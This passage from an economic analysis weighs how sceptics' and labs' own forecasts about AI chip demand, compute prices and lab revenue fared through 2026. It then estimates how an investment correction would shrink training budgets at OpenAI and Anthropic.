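The sceptics' worst mistakes were about demand for chips. In 2024 Cahn thought the shortage was over and that Nvidia's next chip would bring a final surge of buying before growing stockpiles reduced demand. Nvidia's sales rate has almost tripled since. He also expected computing to become a commodity sold at little more than its running cost, but by the summer of 2026 capacity was so scarce that Anthropic paid a large premium to get it short-term.

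Cahn expected the price of computing, which labs buy, to fall. It rose instead, while competition pushed down the price of using models, which labs sell. That combination is worse for the labs than the one he predicted.

Cahn's more modest forecasts did better. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) expected AI use to keep growing while data centres fell behind schedule. He put the industry's revenue from end users at tens of billions of dollars a year, against trillions of dollars of planned investment. This was a fair description at the time, since OpenAI and Anthropic had together earned about $18 billion in 2025.

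Optimists made large errors too. OpenAI has cut its forecast for 2026 revenue by $20 billion. Anthropic expected its revenue to grow about fourfold, but it grew sevenfold in nine months. Outsiders' errors aren't surprising when the companies' own forecasts were so far off.

The sceptics have been wrong about when spending would stop, but it is too early to know whether they are wrong about the returns. Cahn's totals since 2023 add up to $3.1 trillion of required revenue, and almost half of it comes from spending in 2026 on data centres that have barely started to earn anything.

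### What a correction would do to training budgets

S&P Global (2026) divides past investment booms into four phases. In the first, companies build while returns are rising. In the second, they keep building even as financing becomes more expensive. In the third, they overshoot, and the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. In the fourth, investment falls. The large cloud companies have invested $1.1 trillion over the past five years, and analysts expect them to invest another $5.3 trillion by 2030. S&P Global thinks the main danger is that these companies are moving from spending cash to borrowing before the returns are clear. Lenders may not tolerate a disappointing year that a company could accept if it were investing its own profits.

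JPMorgan and the bond investor PIMCO both compare the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. When that boom ended, the equipment maker Lucent's revenue fell by about two-thirds in two years, partly because of a spin-off. Orders for equipment can collapse far faster than use of the equipment already installed. A correction in AI would therefore probably reduce Nvidia's orders well before it affected the labs' training runs.

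OpenAI would be affected soonest. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and about $233 billion over the following four years, or $58 billion a year. The $20 billion it is trying to raise would last about four months at that rate. If it ran out of reserves and couldn't raise more money, it would have to cut spending by $58 billion a year. Its compute is due to cost about $200 billion a year over those four years. If research takes 44% of that, as it seems to in 2026, and OpenAI protects the computing that serves customers, research compute would fall by about two-thirds. The cut would be larger if revenue grew more slowly than OpenAI expects, which is likely in a correction.

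If customers needed less computing than Anthropic expected, its training might at first speed up, because the spare capacity would go to researchers, as in Amodei's example. Anthropic has promised to pay for a large increase in computing until 2030, and most of those contracts are firm. It could keep paying for as long as its cash lasted, and would then have to cancel what it could and renegotiate the rest.

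In a milder correction, investors would keep funding labs but refuse to give them more each year. Training would still grow, but more slowly. Labs could buy more computing with the same money as chips improved, though the yearly increase would be far smaller than the roughly fourfold increase of 2026. Their finances would look better within a year or so, because they would no longer spend so much more on each new generation of models than on the last.
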